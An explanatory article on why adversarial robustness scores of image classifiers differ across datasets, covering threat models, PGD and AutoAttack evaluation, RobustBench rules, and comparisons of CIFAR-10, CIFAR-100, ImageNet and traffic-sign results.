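# Why adversarial robustness results differ between image datasets

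## What an adversarial robustness benchmark measures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, truck or stop sign. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the classifier mislabel it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, gives the example of a stop sign that a machine learning system reads as a speed limit sign after such a change. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to still label altered inputs correctly. A benchmark measures that ability using a fixed set of test images, a fixed rule about which alterations count, and a standard attack.

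An adversarial robustness score depends heavily on the dataset. The same training method can score well on German traffic signs and only moderately on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including image size and uneven numbers of images per class, but evaluating them requires knowing exactly what the score measures.

### Threat models and budgets

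A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model under attack. Xiong and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker can use everything about the model, its training data and its training procedure. A grey-box attacker has part of that information, and a black-box attacker has at most the model's predictions. The main benchmarks assume a white-box attacker, which is the hardest case for the defender.

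The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the attacker's change to an image. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one of these numbers, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value at once by up to 8 on the original scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can alter a few values a lot or many values a little.

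Any such budget assumes that people would give the altered image the same label as the original. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's best-known leaderboard, uses budgets from earlier literature that are meant to be small enough to meet this condition. Without it the test makes no sense, since a classifier should change its answer if the picture now shows something else.

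### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when the attacker does the worst that the budget allows. Its complement, robust error, has a compact definition:

$$\text{robust error}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right]$$

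Here *x* is an image drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, *y* is its true label, *f* is the classifier and δ is the attacker's change. The bracket equals 1 if any change within the budget produces a wrong label and 0 if none does. The expectation averages this over images. This average is a special case of the expected worst-case loss, with the loss set to 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the expected worst-case loss central to the subject in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

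The budget always includes δ = 0, so an image the model already misclassifies counts as a robust error, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Some studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. The two measures are easy to confuse. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under their strongest attack, so the attack success rate was about 48%.

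Robust accuracy also describes only a single budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, and its accuracy dropped sharply just past that value, which a benchmark run at 0.3 would not show. A different approach, which Xiong and colleagues call radius-based, measures the smallest change that fools the model on each image.

### Projected gradient descent

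The maximum in the formula is hard to compute. A 32×32 colour image holds 3,072 numbers, and nobody can try every combination of changes to them. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead search for a change that makes the model misclassify the image.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget it goes like this:

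1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each value in the image, this tells the attacker whether raising or lowering it would make the loss go up.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region: pull any value more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
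5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the label has changed.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, 𝒮 for the set of permitted changes and θ for the network's weights, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the gradient points upward every time, the value reaches 108 after four steps and stays there.

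A network scores lower when the attacker searches harder. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues tested one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at a budget of 8/255. It scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. Restarting from new random points also helps the attacker. Their handwritten-digit network scored 93.2% against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each.

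### Adversarial training

The most durable defence uses the attack as part of training. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples generated against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation over a maximisation. For a training set of *n* images, each with its own change δᵢ, it comes to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

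The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each batch of training images. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images with their correct labels. A count of mistakes has no useful gradient, so the loss *L* is now a smooth quantity such as cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability.

Danskin's theorem justifies alternating like this when the functions are smooth and the inner maxima are exact. Under those conditions, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiment. In their runs, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

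They also found that adversarial training can fail. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. Even when it succeeded, adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of their large CIFAR-10 architecture from 95.2% to 87.3%. It is also slow, since a 7-step attack adds seven gradient computations to every weight update.

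### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

If an attack finds an adversarial example, the model is vulnerable on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one that exists. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

Sometimes arithmetic alone shows that a reported robust accuracy is too high. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, tested only with FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into the same grey square, and no classifier can label that square correctly 70% of the time on a task with many classes.

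PGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This has mostly held for their own networks, but not for many later defences.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to two main causes. One is the fixed step size, which the evaluator must choose and which strongly affects the result. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns its chosen class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant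 can produce this effect without changing any classifications, so the network looks robust but is as easy to fool as before.

A CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues shows how large the error can be. When Croce and Hein attacked it with an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy, its accuracy was 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. The targeted version of the same attack, with a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs, reduced its accuracy to 41.16%.

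Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance:

- PGD with automatic step sizes and the cross-entropy loss.
- PGD with automatic step sizes and the scale-free loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients, so tricks that hide gradients don't stop it.

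AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models that have no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. A CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The Mądry network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about 17 points higher than that of Wang and Zhang's model, despite its lower published figure.

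The strongest attack varies with the dataset, which complicates comparisons between datasets. The scale-free PGD was usually strongest on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while Square Attack was strongest on the digit set MNIST. A study that runs only plain PGD on two datasets may therefore partly measure how well PGD works on each.

### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models mainly with AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues set it up for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It assumes a white-box attacker and fixes the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 leaderboard with a budget of 0.5. The organisers run the evaluation themselves.

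The benchmark's organisers accept only models whose gradients are generally non-zero, which rules out defences that round the input to a few levels. The model must also always give the same output for the same input, and it must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these conditions often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much harder to fool. A new entry also needs a publicly available paper, and its creators must share the trained model with the organisers. Entries without the model can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

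AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. If Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, the software prints a warning, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does. A model by Xiao and colleagues prompted this rule. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues therefore invite other researchers to submit attacks tailored to particular models, and list the result whenever one finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

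The ImageNet leaderboard uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images to save computing time. Models can have different input sizes under the same 4/255 budget, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attacker's search space not fully comparable between models.

### The datasets

Most of the argument about why results differ is based on five datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs, and ImageNet contains larger ones. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains photographs of road signs.

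| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Native size | Usual input size | Balance between classes | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28×28, grey | 28×28 | Nearly even | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32×32, colour | 32×32 | Even | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32×32, colour | 32×32 | Even | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | About 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation set) | Varies, colour | Often 224×224 | Roughly even | 4/255 |
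| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | Varies, colour | 32×32 | Very uneven: over 2,000 images in some classes, about 200 in others | 8/255 |

The budgets are conventions, and the one for MNIST, about 76/255, is more than nine times the one for CIFAR-10. RobustBench set no budget for GTSRB. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied 8/255 to it and three other datasets in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, and Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) used the same value in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*.

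The GTSRB photographs come in many sizes, and researchers usually resize them to 32×32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier then receives 3,072 numbers per image from either dataset. When the nominal perturbation budget is also the same, neither input size nor nominal budget can explain a gap in robust accuracy between the two datasets.

Studies that use GTSRB do not always train on the same data, though. Some researchers set aside 4,410 of the 39,209 training images for validation and train on the remaining 34,799. Chen and colleagues balanced the classes by adding rotated, shifted and tilted copies until each had 10,000 training images. For one experiment, they kept only ten of the classes. Testing robustness in that set-up is a rather different task from testing it with the original, imbalanced training set.

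### Two kinds of difference between datasets

A claim that robustness differs between datasets can refer to either of two experiments. In one, researchers keep a trained model fixed and test it on new images. Croce and colleagues did this with robust models trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the models again on CIFAR-10.1, a new sample of similar photographs; CINIC-10, which draws on a different image source; and CIFAR-10-C, which adds artificial corruptions. Any change in the score reflects a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. The experiment works only when the new images belong to the classes the model was trained on. A CIFAR-10 model can only choose among ten animal and vehicle classes, so it can't label a road sign correctly even without an attack.

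In the other experiment, researchers keep the training recipe fixed and train a new model on each dataset. Sow and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), STL-10 (photographs) and GTSRB, with the same budget throughout. They tested each model on images from its own dataset, so unfamiliar data is not the obvious explanation for differences in their scores. The datasets differed in the number of classes, the number of images per class and the look of the pictures, and any of these differences could have made robust classification easier or harder to learn. The gap between traffic signs and small photographs comes from experiments of this kind, and testing one fixed model on shifted data cannot explain it.

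## How large the differences between datasets are

The clearest evidence comes from studies that use the same training method and the same attack on several datasets. Two such studies included both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In both studies, robust accuracy was higher on traffic signs, by about 13 percentage points in one and about 35 in the other.

### One recipe on four datasets

Sow and colleagues gave each of their four networks 60 passes through its training data, then tested it with 20-step PGD and with AutoAttack at the shared budget of 8/255. These are the results for plain adversarial training:

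| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 88.13% | 59.65% | 57.83% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.21% | 57.82% | 46.27% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 82.10% | 49.29% | 45.22% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 67.11% | 36.28% | 32.58% |

Under AutoAttack, the traffic-sign network scored 12.6 points higher than the CIFAR-10 network and 25.3 points higher than the STL-10 network. With 8,000 or more test images, the random choice of images moves a score by only about a point either way, which is too little to explain these gaps. The scores are averages over all test images, so a network can score well on traffic signs overall and still do poorly on the rarer signs.

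Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by more than 11 points on house numbers, compared with about 4 on each set of photographs and 1.8 on traffic signs. Under PGD, the house-number network looks almost as robust as the traffic-sign network, but under AutoAttack it is roughly level with the CIFAR-10 network.

Sow and colleagues ran these experiments to test their own training method, DONE, which gives extra weight to the training images with the highest loss under attack. They also ran two earlier methods, MAIL and GAIRAT, which set the weights by rules of thumb. The gap between datasets appeared with all five methods tested, which were plain adversarial training, MAIL, GAIRAT and two versions of DONE. Under AutoAttack, traffic signs led CIFAR-10 by 9.4 to 13.5 points, and STL-10 always came last. House numbers scored lower than CIFAR-10 with MAIL and GAIRAT, and higher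 with the other three methods.

A weak attack can hide a difference between datasets. One version of DONE generates its training examples with PGD-style steps, and its networks scored 58.7% on CIFAR-10 and 60.2% on traffic signs against PGD. Against AutoAttack, the same two networks were almost 13 points apart.

### Adversarial patches

The larger gap comes from a different threat model. An adversarial patch is a small square that the attacker pastes onto the image and fills with any pixel values. Unlike faint noise, it is plainly visible. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) used 8×8 patches on 32×32 images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The patch covers 6.25% of the image and has to stay out of the central 10×10 pixels so that it doesn't hide the object.

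Their attack optimises the patch's contents and position together. At each step it updates the patch's pixel values as PGD does, then tests moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right, and keeps the move that raises the loss most, if any does. For the defence, Rao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on batches that were half clean images and half images with such patches.

The attack ran from 33 random starts on each image, and a single success counted as an error. The network trained against the full location search had a robust error of 45.1% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on traffic signs, with clean errors of 8.8% and 2.7%. The attack tests used only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,273 traffic-sign images, so the robust errors have margins of about three and two percentage points, far smaller than the 34.5-point gap between them.

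The size of the gap between CIFAR-10 and traffic signs depends on the training variant, however. Rao and colleagues also compared methods that used the same amount of computation on the attack during training. Under that limit, training on randomly placed patches worked best for CIFAR-10, with a robust error of 35.7% compared with 45.1% in the main result. The same variant had a robust error of 20.0% on traffic signs, so the gap was about 16 points instead of 35.

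The order reversed for networks trained against a patch in one fixed position, which had a robust error of 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and 93.9% on traffic signs when the attacker could move the patch. Position seems to matter especially on traffic signs. Against an undefended network, a patch fixed near the top left corner produced 99.9% error on CIFAR-10 but only 12.5% on traffic signs, perhaps because it mostly covered background. When the patch could move, the error on traffic signs rose to 98.8%, so traffic-sign classifiers have an advantage only after suitable training.

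### Separating clean accuracy from resistance to attack

A network can have higher robust accuracy on one dataset because it classifies more of the unaltered images correctly, or because the attack flips fewer of those correct answers. A simple identity separates the two:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

This follows from the definitions, since an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and the attack then fails. The identity is exact if both accuracies are measured on the same test images.

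In an invented example, one network has 98% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy on one dataset, and another has 85% and 52% on a second dataset. Out of 100 images, the attack flips 38 of the first network's 98 correct answers and 33 of the second's 85, so its success rate is about 39% in both cases. The first network's eight-point lead in robust accuracy comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy.

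In the results of Sow and colleagues for plain adversarial training, AutoAttack's success rate was 34.4% on traffic signs, 44.9% on CIFAR-10, 50.4% on house numbers and 51.5% on STL-10. To see how much each factor contributes to a gap, write *R* for robust accuracy, *C* for clean accuracy and *a* for the attack success rate. The difference between two datasets then splits exactly into two terms:

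$$R_1 - R_2 = (C_1 - C_2)(1-\bar{a}) + \bar{C}\,(a_2 - a_1)$$

The bars mark averages over the two datasets. The first term is the number of points that come from clean accuracy, and the second is the number that come from the attack succeeding less often. In percentage points, with small rounding differences:

| Comparison | Gap in robust accuracy | From clean accuracy | From attack success rate |
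|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB over CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 12.6 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 over STL-10, AutoAttack | 12.6 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| SVHN over STL-10, AutoAttack | 13.7 | 12.8 | 0.9 |
| SVHN over CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 1.1 | 5.8 | −4.8 |
| GTSRB over CIFAR-10, patches | 34.5 | 4.6 | 29.9 |

Clean accuracy therefore accounts for a bit under a third of the traffic-sign advantage under AutoAttack and about an eighth of it under patch attacks. The patch figures are approximate because Rao and colleagues measured clean error on the full CIFAR-10 test set but robust error on the first 1,000 images. In both studies, most of the advantage comes from correct classifications being harder to overturn on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, and this difference still needs an explanation.

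House numbers beat STL-10 by about as much as traffic signs beat CIFAR-10, but nearly all of that gap comes from higher clean accuracy, much as in the invented example. House numbers and CIFAR-10 nearly tie in robust accuracy because the house-number network starts from a clean accuracy 11 points higher but loses a larger share of it under attack.

This split is only arithmetic, and it doesn't mean that raising clean accuracy would raise robust accuracy in proportion. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, for example, MixedNUTS, which blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 83.08% clean accuracy, almost eight points more than the top model. Its robust accuracy is 41.80%, slightly less than the top model's 42.66%.

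### What the leaderboards add

Leaderboards show the best results researchers have reached on each dataset, without holding the model or training method fixed. In April 2026, a very large convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16, led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and the somewhat smaller WideResNet-70-16 led its CIFAR-100 list. For ImageNet, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the leader by AutoAttack score is a Swin-L, a type of transformer network, with an add-on called MeanSparse that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features.

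| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

These records date from 2024 or earlier, since Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found no RobustBench model more recent than 2024. The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high. RobustBench ranks its two CIFAR lists by the strongest attack anyone has reported against each model, and this lowered the scores of MeanSparse models. The best of them on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a tailored attack, and on CIFAR-100 the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

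The leaderboards also omit some strong models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using a model with about a billion parameters trained on about a billion images.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaders have almost the same attack success rate, but the ImageNet attacker has half the budget, and even equal budgets would not guarantee an equally hard test. The amount of training data also differs. The CIFAR-10 leader trained on 300 million extra synthetic images and the CIFAR-100 leader on 50 million, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's study used no additional data. More data and larger networks have helped on CIFAR-10, but the best robust accuracy there is barely more than 70%, compared with about 100% for the best clean accuracy, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment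 Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the current leader.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 can be compared fairly directly because some research groups entered the same architecture on both lists, and the two datasets have the same image size, budget and total number of training images. The leading CIFAR-100 model has a CIFAR-10 counterpart with the same architecture and number of synthetic images. The counterpart scores 70.69%, which is 28 points higher, with about 12 of those points due to clean accuracy and 16 to the attack success rate. A much smaller network, PreActResNet-18, shows nearly the same gap, scoring 56.66% on CIFAR-10 and 28.50% on CIFAR-100 when trained with a million added synthetic images. Going from 10 classes to 100, with a tenth as many original images in each, thus lowers the score by more than twice as many points as going from traffic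 signs to CIFAR-10 did in the experiments of Sow and colleagues.

Some pairs of entries differ in network as well as dataset. One group's method scores 53.42% on CIFAR-10 and 18.95% on CIFAR-100, a gap of over 34 points, but the CIFAR-10 entry uses a WideResNet-34-20 and the CIFAR-100 entry uses a PreActResNet-18. Some of that gap may well come from the smaller network.

### What robust models lose in clean accuracy

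Bunzel estimated how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by comparing 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary networks on the same datasets. For ℓ∞ budgets, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gaps grew to 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points when the comparison was with the best ordinary model of any kind, but they then also included the benefit those models got from newer designs and more training data.

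Even the architecture-matched figures are rough. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model libraries, each with its own training recipe. About half the models had no published figure for their exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of WideResNet-70-16. With exact matches only, the average losses were 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, but the CIFAR-100 average covers just ten models. The loss on CIFAR-100 is clearly the largest either way, though its size is uncertain.

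The ImageNet loss looks similar to the CIFAR-10 loss, but again at half the perturbation budget. The budget seems to affect the size of the loss. For CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, which Bunzel considers a weaker threat, the loss averaged only 3.5 points when compared with models of the same architecture.

Adversarial training also seems to widen the gap in clean accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The median ordinary counterpart had 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100, a difference of about 15 points. The robust models averaged 87.5% and 66.6%, a difference of about 21 points. If so, some of the points in the "clean accuracy" column are a side effect of training for robustness.

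VanillaBench doesn't cover traffic signs, since RobustBench has no leaderboard for them. Comparing the ordinary networks of Rao and colleagues with the adversarially trained networks of Sow and colleagues gives a crude estimate of how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses. On traffic signs, the ordinary ResNet-20 had 97.3% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 88.1%, a difference of about 9 points. On CIFAR-10, they had 90.3% and 82.1%, a difference of about 8 points. The architectures and the traffic-sign test sets differ, so we can conclude only that the loss is probably of the same order on both datasets.

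Training against patches, by contrast, did not increase the error on clean images. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, that error stayed at 2.7% on traffic signs and fell from 9.7% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. They suspect that patched images are so unlike clean ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with ordinary classification.

### Comparisons that change more than the dataset

Many published results can't be used to compare datasets because something else, most often the model, differs too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack results at 4/255 for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, all tested on the same 1,000 images. Robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for a Swin-L. The training recipes also differed, so architecture doesn't explain the whole spread. Still,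 this 20-point spread within one dataset is larger than the gap between traffic signs and CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Comparing a ResNet result on one dataset with a Swin-L result on another could therefore create or hide a large difference between the datasets.

Pooling results from different attacks can also hide differences between datasets. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) tests three network families on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN with PGD, FGSM and random noise, and summarises the results as ranges across both datasets and attacks. For example, DenseNet's lowest adversarial accuracies run from 4.79% to 33.24% and its highest from 21.24% to 78.24%. Random noise doesn't search for a network's weaknesses as PGD does, so a range that pools the two can't show which dataset is harder to defend.

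Even for a single type of attack, the measured error depends on how many steps and random starts the attack gets. When Rao and colleagues gave their patch attack 50 steps and three random starts, the CIFAR-10 network trained against the full location search had a robust error of 24.4%. With 33 starts of up to 1,000 steps each, the error rose to 45.1%. Using the short attack on CIFAR-10 and the long one on traffic signs would have understated the gap between the two datasets by more than half.

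Budgets also vary, sometimes within one study. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests the same seven-layer network with budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. Its main score is also a different quantity, certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which a verifier can prove that no permitted change alters the label. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

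Testing on a subset of images affects overall averages less than results for individual classes. A score near 50% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, which is small compared with a 35-point gap but not with a 5-point one. Rao and colleagues used 1,273 traffic-sign images, an average of about 30 for each of the 43 classes. Sow and colleagues used the full traffic-sign test set, which is roughly ten times as large.

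## Why the same perturbation budget is a different test on each dataset

Sow and colleagues attacked all four datasets with ε = 8/255, but a perturbation of the same size can be barely visible in one kind of image and can erase the object in another.

### What ε fixes and what it leaves open

An ℓ∞ budget limits how far each value in an image may change, but datasets differ in how many values an image has, how much contrast it starts with, how far apart the classes are, and whether a person would still give the altered image its original label.

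Researchers disagree on which dataset should get the larger budget. RobustBench's budget for ImageNet is half its budget for CIFAR-10. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) used 16/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 when measuring how accuracy falls as an attack runs longer.

### How a budget scales with image size

Comparing budgets across image sizes and norms takes a little algebra. Let *d* be the input dimension, the number of values in an image. The ℓp norm of a change δ is

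$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The largest change that an ℓ∞ budget permits moves every value by exactly ε∞. Putting |δᵢ| = ε∞ into the formula gives *d* equal terms, so

$$\epsilon_p = \left(d\,\epsilon_\infty^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} = \epsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}$$

For the ℓ2 norm, *p* is 2 and the factor is the square root of *d*. As *p* grows, the factor approaches 1, which is why an ℓ∞ budget can stay the same when the image gets bigger. These are the largest ℓ2 changes that the usual ℓ∞ budgets allow:

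| Dataset | Input | *d* | ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10, GTSRB | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

The ImageNet attacker can make a change with 3.5 times the ℓ2 length of the CIFAR-10 attacker's, though each value moves only half as far. If typical pixel values are similar, the ℓ2 length of the picture also grows with the square root of *d*, so a 224×224 image is about seven times as long as a 32×32 one. The ImageNet change is therefore half as large as the CIFAR-10 change relative to the picture.

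Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, recommend this scaling because it keeps the ratio of image magnitude to perturbation magnitude constant across norms and image sizes. They suggest that a constant ratio could correspond to a fixed threshold of human perception, but they did not test this on people. Whether larger inputs also make networks easier to fool is a separate question.

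The standard budgets follow the scaling rule for some norms and not for others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the reference values for three norms. Dividing each by *d*^(1/*p*) gives the equivalent change per value:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 budget | Per value | ImageNet budget | Per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | 12 | 1.0/255 | 40 | 0.07/255 |
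| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 |

Per input value, the ℓ2 budgets are nearly equal, but the ℓ1 budget for ImageNet is only about a fifteenth of the one for CIFAR-10. Any comparison of robustness between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models therefore depends on the norm.

### When a permitted change alters the true label

Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if perturbations leave the correct label unchanged, and the budget at which they can change it depends on the images.

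The same budget is a different test partly because datasets differ in contrast. An attacker with a budget of ε can darken a bright region by ε and brighten a darker neighbour by ε, which shrinks the difference between them by up to 2ε. Most pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1. At a budget of 0.3, the background can rise to about 0.3 and the pen strokes can fall to about 0.7, but the digit is still easy to read. At 0.5, the attacker can turn the whole image grey.

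How much an attacker can hide in a photograph depends on its contrast. At 8/255, the attacker can shift each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, and so reduce the contrast between two areas by up to 16. That does little to a black numeral on a white sign in daylight, but it could hide the same numeral in a very dark photograph. Recognising an animal in a small photograph may depend on a few faint pixels that show an ear or a muzzle, and the attacker can erase these and draw others. Traffic signs have bold shapes and colours so that drivers can tell them apart, which should make most sign images harder to alter than animal images. But two speed limit signs may differ in only one digit, and at 32×32 a digit is a few pixels wide.

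The size of a change relative to the image doesn't reliably show whether the image still fits its label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) puts the ℓ2 size of the image content at about 11 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. By that measure, the usual MNIST budget allows a change about three-quarters as large as the content, and the CIFAR-10 budget only about a ninth. Yet people can still read the altered digits but can't always recognise the altered CIFAR-10 objects. The same experiments also included large changes designed to turn the objects into coloured noise while the network kept its original answer with almost total confidence.

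A change can be visible without affecting the label, as with noise over a sign that is still obviously a stop sign, so visibility sets a separate limit. On greyscale images from paper ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that changes were imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. By contrast, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which surveyed 330 people on whether they could spot altered images, used 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image.

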